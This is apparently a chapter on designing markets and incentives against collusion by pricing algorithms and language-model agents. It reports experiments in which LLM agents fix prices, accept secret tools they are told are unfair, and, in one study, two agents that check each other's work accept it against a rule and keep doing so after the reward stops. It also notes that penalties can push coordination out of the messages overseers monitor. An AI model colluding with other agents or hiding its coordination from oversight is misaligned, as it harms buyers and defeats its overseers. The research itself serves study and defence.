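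An agent that knows the rate of pay for each part of a task, such as speed and accuracy, will exploit those rates. If they are equal, it puts all its effort into the part it finds easier. If the designer pays just enough extra for accuracy that an agent who finds it harder is willing to do both parts, an agent who finds accuracy easier has even more reason to neglect speed. Ederer and colleagues prove that offering a choice of fixed, known rates can't get both kinds of agent to work on both parts, because the pay scheme that suits one kind is even more attractive to the other.

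Their remedy is to make the rates uncertain. In the simplest version, the designer tosses a coin to decide which part to pay for, and the agent chooses its effort without knowing the result. If it neglects the harder part and the coin goes against it, it earns only its base pay. An agent that dislikes risk will therefore insure itself by doing some of both. At a pay rate of 1 per unit of performance, the formulas reduce to

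easy effort − hard effort = ln(c)/r

easy effort + c × hard effort = 1/(1 + c),

where r measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. With c = 1.25 and r = 1, the agent puts 0.32 units of effort into the easier part and 0.10 into the harder one. With r = 4, the split is 0.23 and 0.17, which is much closer to even. Below an r of about 0.5, the agent ignores the harder part altogether, just as it would if it knew the rates.

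Vagueness costs the designer money, because a risk-averse agent wants extra pay for accepting a gamble. Ederer and colleagues show that known rates are better if the designer knows which part of the work the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough, or if the designer's need for balance is weaker than the agent's preference for one part. A random rule works best when that preference is slight, or when the agent is very risk-averse and the designer can measure performance accurately.

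This is not very encouraging for a designer of software agents. A standard Q-learning seller estimates average long-run profit, so it is indifferent to risk, and a coin toss would not make it balance its effort. A language-model agent may behave as if it disliked risk, but the designer would have to test for that first. The result also depends on paying a fixed rate per unit. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated known formula could do better than the coin toss, but set such formulas aside partly because people struggle to understand them, which may not be a problem for software.

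Random checks can work even on agents indifferent to risk. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) compares telling students what an exam will cover with telling drivers where the police are. A designer who oversees ten separate copies of the two-seller market, and can inspect only one per period, must likewise choose whether to announce which one. Each seller gains 2 per period by colluding fully. If the fine is 30 and the designer keeps the inspection's location secret, each colluding seller expects to lose 3, so all ten pairs compete. Announcing the location would leave nine pairs free to collude. But if the fine is only 15, the expected loss is 1.5 and a secret inspection deters nobody, while an announced one still deters the pair being inspected.

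Lazear reaches a similar conclusion about exams. Students who find learning hard need concentrated incentives, so the examiner should tell them exactly what the test requires. Secrecy spreads a penalty over everything the designer might check, so it works only if the penalty is large enough to still motivate people once it is spread out.

### A limit as a meeting point

When there are several agents, an announced limit also gives them a number that each knows the others have read. Suppose the designer tells both sellers that it will punish any margin above 5. If each produces 3.5 units, the margin is exactly 5 and each earns 17.5, compared with 16 when they compete.

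They still need a threat to hold this together. A seller that cheats does best by producing 4.25 units, which earns it 18.06 once. If the other then returns to 4 units for good, cheating doesn't pay as long as

17.5 ≥ 18.06(1 − δ) + 16δ,

which holds when δ is at least 3/11, or about 0.27. Full collusion at 3 units each required about 0.53. The limit thus points the sellers to an arrangement that earns them less than full collusion but is easier to keep up.

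The same arrangement was already among the many outcomes that the folk theorem allows, so they could have reached it without the limit. But they would have had no reason to expect each other to choose it. Economists use the term "focal point" for an outcome that stands out enough for people to expect each other to choose it.

Whether buyers lose depends on what the sellers would otherwise have done. Consumer surplus is 24.5 at a margin of 5, compared with 32 under competition and 18 under full collusion. The limit raises consumer surplus by 6.5 if the pair would have colluded fully, and lowers it by 7.5 if a competing pair raises its margin to the limit. If every pair moved to the limit, buyers would gain on average only if more than 54% of pairs would have colluded fully without it.

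The best-known evidence that this happens comes from credit cards. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) studied the American market in the 1980s, when many states capped the interest rate that card issuers could charge. In a working-paper version, they report that well over half of the issuers that faced a cap charged exactly that rate. An issuer might do so because the cap keeps it from charging more, so they built a model to distinguish this from tacit collusion. The model indicated that a significant share of issuers matched caps that were not holding them back.

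Knittel and Stango found that more new issuers entered where the model indicated tacit collusion, and fewer where it indicated that the cap was holding rates down. This supports their reading, because high profits should attract entrants and a tight cap should put them off. Tacit collusion at the caps was common early in the decade and became harder to sustain as the market became national.

Laboratory experiments have not reproduced the effect. Engelmann and Normann (2009), in *Price ceilings as focal points?*, tested and rejected it. Engelmann and Müller (2011), in *Collusion through price ceilings?*, suspected that earlier experiments had made collusion too difficult, so they designed theirs to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible. Collusion was as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and the one-shot Nash equilibrium predicted prices fairly well. Engelmann and Müller suggest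 that the field studies may need another interpretation.

However, one field study is hard to reinterpret. *The Impact of Maximum Markup Regulation on Prices*, presented at the German research institute ZEW, examines the repeal of limits on wholesale and retail markups for fresh fruit and vegetables. Five products that had never had a limit served as a comparison. After the repeal, both wholesale and retail prices of the other products fell significantly. Removing the limits should have raised prices if they had been holding markups down, and changed nothing if they had been irrelevant. Wholesalers' use of the limits as a focal point explains the fall. A Canadian study of gasoline, which Knowledge Problem quotes in *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets*, is weaker evidence. It compared cities in the Atlantic provinces, which had price ceilings, with cities in Ontario and Quebec and linked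 the ceilings to higher prices, but it had no data on individual firms and could not confirm collusion.

The laboratory results suggest that a number alone doesn't make competitors collude. The number probably matters more to firms that already deal with one another regularly and only need to agree on a price. Many software agents are in that position, since they may meet the same rivals thousands of times. A designer can avoid the danger by setting the limit at the competitive margin of 4, but only if the designer knows that margin.

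### Warnings against penalties

A designer can also state the goal as a prohibition, with or without a penalty. Garra tested both versions in the price market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents and seven runs for each combination of prompt and remedy. The table shows average prices under the prompt that had produced high prices (P1) and the one that had produced low prices (P2). The index here measures price instead of profit.

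| Remedy | Price, P1 | Index, P1 | P1 runs above the competitive price | Price, P2 | Index, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was watching and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties". Agents that ignored it faced no consequences, but the warning still removed more than half of the price increase under P1. Prices stayed above the competitive level in six of the seven runs.

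Garra did not tell the agents about the damages and only reduced the profits they saw. Each seller built up a running total of its overcharges, calculated as the amount by which its price exceeded the competitive price, multiplied by the units it sold. Each period, the seller lost a fraction of that total. The fraction represented the probability of detection and rose with recent prices. A seller that held the monopoly price would eventually lose about 99% of each period's overcharge, leaving it with roughly the competitive margin on fewer sales.

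The probability of detection starts to rise once the average price reaches about 1.56, a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Just below that price, the penalty takes 3% of the overcharge. Sellers that knew the formula could have coordinated on a price of about 1.56, much as the two sellers coordinate on a margin of 5. The agents in the experiment, which had to learn from their profits, averaged 1.51 under P1. A version of the experiment that gave agents the formula would test whether they can find the threshold and raise prices no further.

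A penalty without such a threshold would remove the meeting point. In the two-seller quantity market, suppose the designer charges each seller a share s of its overcharge, counting from the competitive margin of 4. The output that is then best for the two sellers jointly is

q = 3 + s/(1 − s) each, up to a maximum of 4.

At s = ¼ the agents would restrict output to 3.33 units each, and at s = ½ they would gain nothing by restricting it. But if the designer mistakenly counts from a margin of 5, the best joint choice at s = ½ is 3.5 units each, so the agents have a meeting point again.

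The third seller in Garra's experiment set a random price close to the old competitive level. With three sellers, the competitive price for the two agents falls to about 1.39, and the index in that row uses that price as its benchmark. Adding the third seller had the largest effect of the remedies, but that effect combines ordinary competition with any disruption of the agents' coordination. With seven runs per cell and only one model, the ranking of the warning and the damages is provisional.

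*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one on a larger scale. Two firms, each run by a language model, chose quantities of two products, and each had a cost advantage in one of them. Earlier language-model agents had colluded in this kind of market by dividing it up, one product per firm. The researchers ran 90 games with no rule, 90 with a written "constitution" that prohibited collusion, and 90 with enforcement, using three models in six pairings.

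The constitution prohibited the agents from dividing the market or restricting output, and included an explanation that both harm consumers and a warning that the agents' decisions might be monitored. Under enforcement, software monitored the market for signs of coordination and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Each firm also received a notice of its status every round. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

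| | No rule | Written constitution | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The constitution made little difference on average, and its effect varied by model. With Grok-4 Fast in both seats, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the grade in all six pairings. The enforcement software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and acted at least once in 81 of the 90 games.

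The grades probably overstate how much buyers gained. They measure how far each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, which are also the main things the enforcers penalised. The notices even included advice to firms to "diversify across commodities". Two firms that each made half the monopoly output of both products would get a grade of 0 while charging the full monopoly price, although a separate alarm for near-identical outputs might catch them. This is the problem Ederer and colleagues describe, in which an agent that knows how it is scored acts to improve its score. Profits fell by only 16%, and fines may account for some of that. Enforcement clearly changed what the firms did, but prices would be a better measure of whether it served the system-level objective.

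Penalties can also make collusion harder to detect. In an experiment with people, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2020) found that firms talked less explicitly about fixing prices when they faced sanctions (*Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*). A designer who monitors agents' messages may therefore find less collusion after introducing fines, even if the agents are still coordinating.

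### Taking an advantage described as unfair

In these markets, an agent might not realise that a high price harms anyone. But in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a tool and told them plainly that it was secret and unfair to the other players. Agents in two group games could share the tool, either a private message channel or private strategic advice, with one partner. They could also decline it without penalty.

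Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the advice 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one.

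The designer's description did affect those models, but only when someone labelled the tool as unfair, and an outsider who wants agents to collude has no reason to supply that label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused tools indiscriminately, including fair ones that every player could use. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the fair tools every time, so it did distinguish between fair and unfair offers.

The models' willingness came partly from the instruction to win. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, and the open-weight models did not change. These were games, one of them built around bluffing, so some models may have treated an unfair advantage as part of the play. In a market, they might be more careful, or they might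 treat an unfair advantage as part of making a profit.

A designer could make use of refusals, because an alliance needed a willing partner. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always declined. As a result, although GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret advice it received, only 3% of those offers led to a working alliance.

### Collusion after the reward stops

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether removing the incentives for collusion ends it, using pairs of agents that checked each other's work. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete record of how the partner had done it. The record never fitted into the messages they could send, so the rule required them to reject everything, while the reward favoured acceptance. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted anyway.

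Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions, using 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes that were collusive.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
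| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No pair started colluding without a reward, but most pairs that had started continued after the reward was removed. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion every time, which suggests that the agents were repeating their own past behavior. They resemble the sellers that produce 3 units out of habit, whose behavior would not change if a designer corrected only the incentives.

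The penalty's weak effect is not very surprising, because it gave agents only a slight reason to change. Accepting good work earned 10 points, and the penalty for accepting it without the full record was also 10, so an agent that did this netted zero, the same as for rejecting good work. Agents also had just four episodes in which to notice the penalty, whereas Garra's agents had 300 periods to learn from larger losses. The audit message, which named the violation, made a great difference to GPT-6-Luna, but it always came with the penalty, so the experiment cannot show what the message would have done alone.

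Replacing one agent only partly stopped the collusion. Without the reward, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its decisions. With the reward, many pairs returned to colluding within five episodes, including pairs that combined different models. For two of the three models, collusion returned faster than it had developed when both agents were new.

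Making the rule possible to follow worked best. When Cahyono let complete records through and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. It is debatable how far ignoring the original rule counts as collusion, since nobody could satisfy it and still get work done. Cahyono considers the original lapse a reasonable adaptation. The experiment also included only pairs that had colluded fairly quickly, and they may hold on to the habit more firmly than others.

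### When a stated goal needs incentives

If agents lose nothing by obeying, a designer can reasonably start by stating the goal clearly and giving them a procedure they can follow. This may still fail, as it did with o3, which withheld information even though it had nothing to lose by sharing it. If obeying reduces the agents' profit, the designer also needs to add incentives, unless there is good evidence that the agents care about the goal for its own sake. A warning may lower prices for a while, as Garra's did, but the market doesn't reward agents for continuing to heed it.

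Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the incentive must be large enough that the probability of detection times the penalty is at least the gain from colluding. In the two-seller market, full collusion earns each seller an extra 2 per period. If the designer detects it one time in ten, the penalty has to be at least 20, which is more than the 18 a colluding seller earns in a period.

Smaller penalties still help, because they make the sellers' own threats less effective. Let F be the expected fine per period while both sellers produce 3, and suppose cheating ends the fines. With outputs limited to 3 or 4, collusion then holds only if

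18 − F ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 16δ, that is, when δ ≥ (2 + F)/4.

An expected fine of 1 raises the δ needed to sustain collusion from 0.5 to 0.75. It would therefore stop a pair with δ = 0.7 from colluding, even though collusion would still be worth 17 per period to each agent.

False alarms weaken deterrence. If the designer's test flags colluding sellers in 30% of periods and competing sellers in 20%, only the 10-point difference discourages collusion. A penalty of 20 would be just enough to deter it, but sellers that compete honestly would pay 4 per period on average, a quarter of their profit. The designer would do better to improve the test before raising the penalty.

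## Seeing what the other agents do

A designer's fine deters only conduct that the designer can detect, and the sellers' threats against each other deter only conduct that the sellers can detect. If two sellers each keep to 3 units, the threat of retaliation deters one from producing 4 only if the other would notice and produce 4 as well. The first seller also has to expect this response and care enough about later profits. The other seller can respond only if it notices, which depends on monitoring, meaning what an agent can observe of the others' past actions or results.

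Good monitoring doesn't guarantee the later steps of collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a language-model seller with a long-run goal faced one told to maximize only immediate profit. Both followed the other's prices closely. The seller with the long-run goal settled at $1.65, below the collusive price of $1.80, and wrote that this avoided a price war with an opponent charging about $1.60. Monitoring didn't give it a way to deter the other seller, which had no reason to consider future losses.

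### How long a cheater can hide

Suppose the other seller finds out only after k periods. The cheater earns 20 in each of those periods and 16 in every later one. If we multiply all the discounted sums by 1 − δ, the first k periods carry a total weight of 1 − δᵏ and the rest carry δᵏ. Keeping to 3 units is therefore at least as good as cheating when

18 ≥ 20(1 − δᵏ) + 16δᵏ.

This simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/2, or

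δ ≥ 2^(−1/k).

If the other seller discovers cheating after one period, the threshold is 0.50. It rises to 0.71 if discovery takes two periods and to 0.84 if it takes four. The price-setting version of the market has the same thresholds, because there too a cheater gains as much in each period before discovery as it loses in each period afterwards.

The formula also shows how long a delay the sellers can tolerate. At δ = 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues gave their algorithms, collusion survives a delay of up to 13 periods, and at δ = 0.99 it survives up to 68. If a firm values a profit one year away at 90% of the same profit now, collusion would break down only if cheating stayed hidden for more than six and a half years, however often the firm's software resets prices. Publishing market data a day late would do very little against such a firm, but it could do much more against software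 tuned to count profits only a few periods ahead.

Withholding the data may not create a delay. In the two-seller market, the margin is 12 minus total output, so a seller that produced 3 units and sees a margin of 5 knows that the other produced 4. The sellers can hide their output from each other only if something else also moves the margin.

### Price wars that nobody provoked

The economist George Stigler put this problem at the centre of the theory of collusion in 1964. He considered sellers that agree on a price and then offer secret discounts to particular buyers. The other sellers cannot see the discounts, only that they have lost some customers, which also happens by chance. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, trace to Stigler the view, now standard in textbooks and in the 2010 US merger guidelines, that firms collude more easily when they can observe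 one another's prices and sales.

Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out in 1984 how firms might collude despite such noise. In a version of their idea for the two-seller market, demand varies and each seller sees only whether the margin was normal or low. When each produces 3 units, weak demand makes the margin low in a share *a* of periods. When one produces 4, the margin is low in a larger share *b*. The sellers each produce 3 until they see a low margin, and then each produces 4.

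Assume for now that they never return to 3. Let X be the value of the collusive arrangement over and above earning 16 in every period. Each seller gains 2 this period, and the arrangement survives into the next with probability 1 − a, so

X = 2 + δ(1 − a)X.

Cheating brings 2 more at once but lowers the chance of survival by b − a. It doesn't pay as long as δ(b − a)X ≥ 2, and substituting for X gives

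δ ≥ 1/(1 + b − 2a).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the threshold is 0.71, compared with 0.50 when the sellers can see each other's output perfectly. If b is no more than twice a, this scheme fails no matter how patient the sellers are, because low margins are not a reliable enough sign of cheating.

Sellers more patient than the threshold don't need to punish for ever. They can return to 3 units after a price war just long enough to deter cheating. The expected cost of the extra wars that cheating causes must then equal the 2 it gains, so each war must cost a seller 2/(b − a). Wars start in a share a of the collusive periods even though nobody cheats, and the average profit during collusion and war together is

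18 − 2a/(b − a),

or 17.6 with the same numbers. Both sellers may be fairly sure that weak demand caused the low margin, but they have to fight anyway. If they let it pass, each could cheat and blame demand. A designer who sees prices collapse from time to time therefore can't conclude that the sellers compete, or that one of them has broken ranks.

Better information makes the arrangement easier to sustain. If the sellers see a low margin in 90% of the periods in which one cheats, instead of 60%, the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.59 and average profit rises to 17.75. Michihiro Kandori proved a general version of this in 1992, showing that more precise public signals can enlarge but never shrink the set of payoffs that the players can sustain. Players who receive a more precise signal can still do anything they could do before, because they can agree to blur it, for instance by tossing a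 public coin to decide whether to ignore it.

Kandori's result covers players who all see the same signal and respond only to what all of them have seen. If each agent has private information about the others, nobody can make it ignore that information, and Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that the argument then fails completely.

### Cartels that hid their own figures

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members could learn about each other. In the 1990s, European makers of isostatic graphite, a material used for electrodes and semiconductors, held secret meetings about the Italian market. They passed around a calculator and each firm typed in its sales, so everyone saw the total but not each other's figures. Makers of copper plumbing tubes, whose cartel ran from 1988 to 2001, at first circulated a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries by country. From 1998 they exchanged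 data through a statistical bureau that returned only aggregates. Both cartels were already breaking the law, so they are very unlikely to have done this to comply with it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation is that information about rivals helps a cartel catch cheats and adjust its prices to the market, but also helps each member choose the best time and way to cheat. They illustrate this with two sellers who each bring a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Without a weather forecast, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and on average each earns half the monopoly profit. With a forecast, both bring whatever will sell that day and split a smaller profit.

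In Sugaya and Wolitzky's main model, each firm has a home market where its costs are lowest. The firms collude by charging the monopoly price at home and staying out of one another's markets. Their proof shows that more precise information about rivals' prices and sales never makes this plan easier to sustain, and under further technical conditions makes it strictly harder. The result relies on assumptions that remove the usual benefits of information. A firm always knows when someone has sold in its home market, so it doesn't need its rivals' figures to detect an invasion. Knowing about demand abroad doesn't help it set its home price. Firms know one another's costs, so they can punish an invader by pricing at cost. The model also assumes that a signal about one price reveals nothing directly about other prices, costs or demand. This leaves a firm with little use for the figures except to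 work out which foreign market is worth invading and how low a price it would need to charge there.

The effect need not be large. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example with ten firms in which demand in each market switches between high and low. If demand has a 0.8 probability of staying the same from one period to the next, their formulas imply that seeing everyone's prices and sales, instead of only total industry sales, raises the gain from the best invasion by 14% and the discount factor the cartel needs from about 0.79 to 0.81.

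When firms can't always detect an invasion, a cartel does best with partial information, because firms need some information to catch an invader but would know exactly when to invade if they saw everything. Information can also hurt a cartel when demand and costs never change, if the collusive plan itself alternates between high and low prices. But the proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, unless one market is far larger than the other.

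The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Three of four European cartels that relied heavily on aggregated figures divided the market by home territory or customer, compared with ten of 20 others. Sugaya and Wolitzky say this sort of correlation is not statistically significant. Firms may also have wanted privacy because it made them more willing to report honest numbers, but some of the cartels could audit their members, which would have made privacy less necessary for this purpose.

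None of this helps the designer of the two-seller market. In a separate paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that full transparency is best for colluders when firms choose quantities repeatedly and demand is linear, as in that market. When both sellers keep to 3 units in every period, each already knows what the other will do next, so a record of past output would not help either one cheat. Their warning matters more in markets where demand shifts and agents split up customers or products, as some language-model agents have done. Hiding the agents' sales from one another in such a market could protect the split.

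### Fruit pickers who watched one another

The best evidence that monitoring matters among people comes from *Social preferences and the response to incentives*, a study of a fruit farm by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul. At first, the farm paid each picker according to how much they picked compared with the average. Working harder raised the average and so lowered everyone else's pay. If all the pickers had worked half as hard, they would have earned the same, at the farm's expense.

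The farm later switched to piece rates, which paid a fixed sum per kilogram regardless of how much the others picked. The average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates. Bandiera and colleagues calculate that this gap is larger than it would be if workers had cared only about themselves under the old scheme, but smaller than if they had put full weight on the group's earnings. In the notation used for the sellers, the workers behaved as if λ were between 0 and 1. Under the old scheme, they held back more when they worked beside friends.

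The pickers held back only where they could observe one another. On a crop whose tall, dense bushes hid them from their neighbours, the old scheme did not reduce productivity. If kindness rather than threats explained their restraint, they should have held back whether or not anyone could see them. The pattern fits an arrangement that the workers enforced by watching one another. This is close to the sellers' problem, with the farm in the buyers' position.

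The two crops may have differed in other ways that affected effort, and the farm changed the pay scheme for everyone at once, so Bandiera and colleagues had to separate its effect from changes over the season. Still, the evidence comes from people doing their ordinary paid jobs, and most evidence on software agents is much further from practice. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, finds few studies of agents trading together in a live market.

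### What language-model sellers do with a rival's price

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game for three to eight agents. Each had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public price board.

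Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Sellers with identical products and costs also charge identical prices when they compete, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. The same article reports that agents built on one model tend to make the same choices, even giving their code the same name, so some of the matching might have happened without the board. Running the game without the board would help settle this.

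*How language model agents reshape price competition*, by Martin Bichler and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, comes closest to that comparison. They began with two Gemini 3 Flash agents in the price market of Calvano and colleagues, using Fish and colleagues' prompt P1. Every period, each agent saw a separate entry for each of the last 100 periods, including the rival's price. The researchers then changed what the agents saw and ran each version five times. The index again measures price instead of profit, and covers the last 100 periods of each run.

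| What each seller had to work with | Average price index |
|---|---|
| Full history, including the rival's price | 0.97 |
| Full history without the rival's price | 0.56 |
| Summary of the history, including the rival's price | 0.53 |
| Summary without the rival's price | 0.31 |
| Summary without the rival's price, with a set of price probabilities revised every 50 periods | 0.14 |

Of the changes made one at a time, hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history lowered prices most. How the agents expressed their decisions made little difference. Choosing from a list of 21 prices, or giving a probability for each one, left the index slightly above 1 as long as the agents could still see the full history and the rival's price.

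Buyers' surplus was 66.1 per period in the last version in the table, compared with 33.7 when the agents had everything and 71.5 under competition. Agents in the low-price versions also stood to gain much less from changing their prices than those in the high-price versions, which suggests that the low-price agents were competing rather than making mistakes that happened to favour buyers.

The averages for single changes are rough. With the rival's price hidden, the five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, and the highest was within the range of runs where the agents saw everything (0.92 to 1.01). With the summary, all five runs were below that range. Bichler and colleagues treat the figures as evidence about the mechanism, not as precise estimates, and all the figures come from one model with one prompt.

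The reason a summary lowers prices even when it covers the rival is less obvious. The summary had one line for each price the seller had tried, with average sales, average profit and similar statistics. An agent could learn from it that a price of 1.90 had been profitable, but would struggle to work out that the rival had cut its price just after the agent cut its own. The full history preserves that order of events, which an agent needs to connect a price cut with the response to it. Cutting the history to the last five periods, which is long enough to show both, did not lower prices at all. The index was 1.13, with agents choosing from the list of 21 prices.

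The agents' notes mostly fit this pattern. With everything visible, 98% of the notes mentioned the rival's reactions, price wars, undercutting or something similar. This fell to 45% when the rival's price was hidden, and to 3–6% when the agents also had only a summary. When they had only a summary but the rival's price wasn't hidden, the share was 82%, even though prices fell about as much as when the rival's price was hidden. So the agents could still write about the rival after losing much of their ability to keep prices high.

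Hiding prices doesn't always produce competition. In one run, one agent could see its rival's price but the other couldn't, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. The agent that couldn't see prices could still tell from its own sales that high prices were safe whenever its rival kept its price high, and it raised its own price in response. The lower of the two prices averaged 0.26, compared with a unit cost of 0.10 and a monopoly price of 0.36.

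### Using a rival's price to compete

So far, more information about rivals has mostly helped agents collude. But a seller can also use this information to calculate what it should have produced. If seller 1 produced 3 units and learns that seller 2 also produced 3, it can work out that 4.5 units would have earned it more. A learning algorithm can make this calculation after every period and shift towards the output that would have earned the most. Because the calculation takes the rival's output as given, the algorithm shifts towards producing more whenever the rival holds back.

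Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning algorithms, in every possible pairing, in the market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Each pairing ran ten times, for ten million periods each time. All seven algorithms had access to the rival's price, but only three used it to calculate what other prices would have earned. The other four learned only from their own profits.

When both sellers used the rival's price, they reached competitive prices within the first 10,000 periods. When only one did, they typically took 50,000. When neither did, the median was 600,000 periods, and some pairs took several million. But two copies of the UCB algorithm, which learns only from its own profit, stayed close to the monopoly price, and one pair in which at least one seller used the rival's price also stayed well above the competitive level.

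An opponent of this kind can hold down a language model's prices too. In Calvano and colleagues' market, agents with prompt P1 and the full history scored about 0.9 to 1.1 on the price index against other language-model agents. Against a learner that calculated what each price would have earned, the same sort of agent averaged 0.04 over five runs. The agent had the same information about its rival in both cases, but the learner kept moving towards whichever price would have earned the most, so the two could not sustain a high price.

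Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found a similar effect in auctions, where colluding buyers keep their bids low. Two Q-learning algorithms bid for an item worth 1 to each of them, choosing among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and under competition both would bid 0.95. After each auction, the algorithms learned only whether they had won. The seller's average revenue ended up at 0.24 in first-price auctions, compared with 0.95 in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid.

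The bids stay low because the algorithms rely on out-of-date estimates. Suppose both bid 0.30, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one raises its bid to 0.40, it wins every time and earns 0.60. The other now never wins, so it moves up too, and at 0.40 each they earn 0.30 on average. Both still have a high estimate of what 0.30 earns, from when they were both bidding it, so they eventually drift back down.

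Banchio and Skrzypacz then let each bidder learn the lowest bid that would have won. An algorithm can use this to update its estimate for every possible bid, including those it didn't make:

new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × (what the bid would have earned + 0.99 × the highest current estimate).

A bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing against a rival bidding 0.40. The estimate for 0.30 falls quickly, so neither bidder goes back to it. In 500 simulations with this feedback, bids ended up close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders the same figure in 2019, when it moved one of its advertising exchanges from second-price to first-price auctions.

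The low bids that this feedback corrected may be less common than the first result suggests. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), they depend on the algorithms' very optimistic starting values, and bids are significantly higher when Q-learning competes with a different kind of algorithm.

### Why the same data works both ways

Banchio and Skrzypacz's algorithms could use the auctioneer's feedback only to work out which bid would have been best. The feedback was the lowest bid that would have won, which in a two-bidder auction reveals the rival's bid. According to the theory of repeated games, this should have made collusion easier. But the algorithms kept no record of earlier auctions beyond their estimates, so they could not make their next bid depend on what the rival had just done, and therefore could not punish it.

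Calvano and colleagues' algorithms were also Q-learners, but their choice of price could depend on the rival's last price, so they could learn to respond differently to high and low prices. They updated only the estimate for the price they had charged. They could punish a price cut but could not calculate what other prices would have earned, and their prices stayed high.

Seeing a rival's price supports competition when an agent uses it to work out what it should have charged, and collusion when the agent uses it to predict how the rival will react next time. A language model can do either. When given the full history, Bichler and colleagues' agents sometimes noted that a lower price would raise profit immediately, but rejected it because the rival might later cut its own price. The effect of disclosure is therefore hard to predict without knowing how the agents use the data.

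A designer can still choose a form of disclosure that favours the competitive use. A bidder can evaluate all its alternatives if it knows the lowest bid that would have won. With two bidders, this also reveals the rival's bid, but with ten it doesn't reveal who made that bid or what the other eight did, so it is a poor basis for punishing a particular bidder. A full list of named bids would mostly add information that helps with retaliation. This is an inference from how the algorithms work, and Banchio and Skrzypacz did not test it. Their experiment with feedback had only two bidders, neither of which could retaliate.

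### Blurring the data

A designer could release less precise data instead of fully disclosing or withholding it. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give pricing agents delayed or aggregated figures, though they don't expect this to guarantee competition. Zhang (2025), in *Too Noisy to Collude?*, proposes adding carefully chosen random errors to the pooled market data that pricing software uses. The idea comes from differential privacy, which adds noise to a data set to hide individual records while keeping the overall statistics accurate.

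In Zhang's model, two firms sell similar products and use shared software to estimate each other's demand. A cartel forms as its members repeatedly adjust their planned prices towards one another. Noise in the demand estimates slows this down, but it also distorts the prices of firms that are not colluding. Suppose each firm's sales equal 100 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and production costs nothing. If both firms know this, Zhang's formula gives a competitive price of 66.7. If each overestimates the other's basic demand of 100 by 10%, both charge 68.0. Larger errors can push a firm's price so high that it sells nothing. Zhang therefore derives a range of noise levels that are strong enough to disrupt a cartel but weak enough to spare honest firms and their customers.

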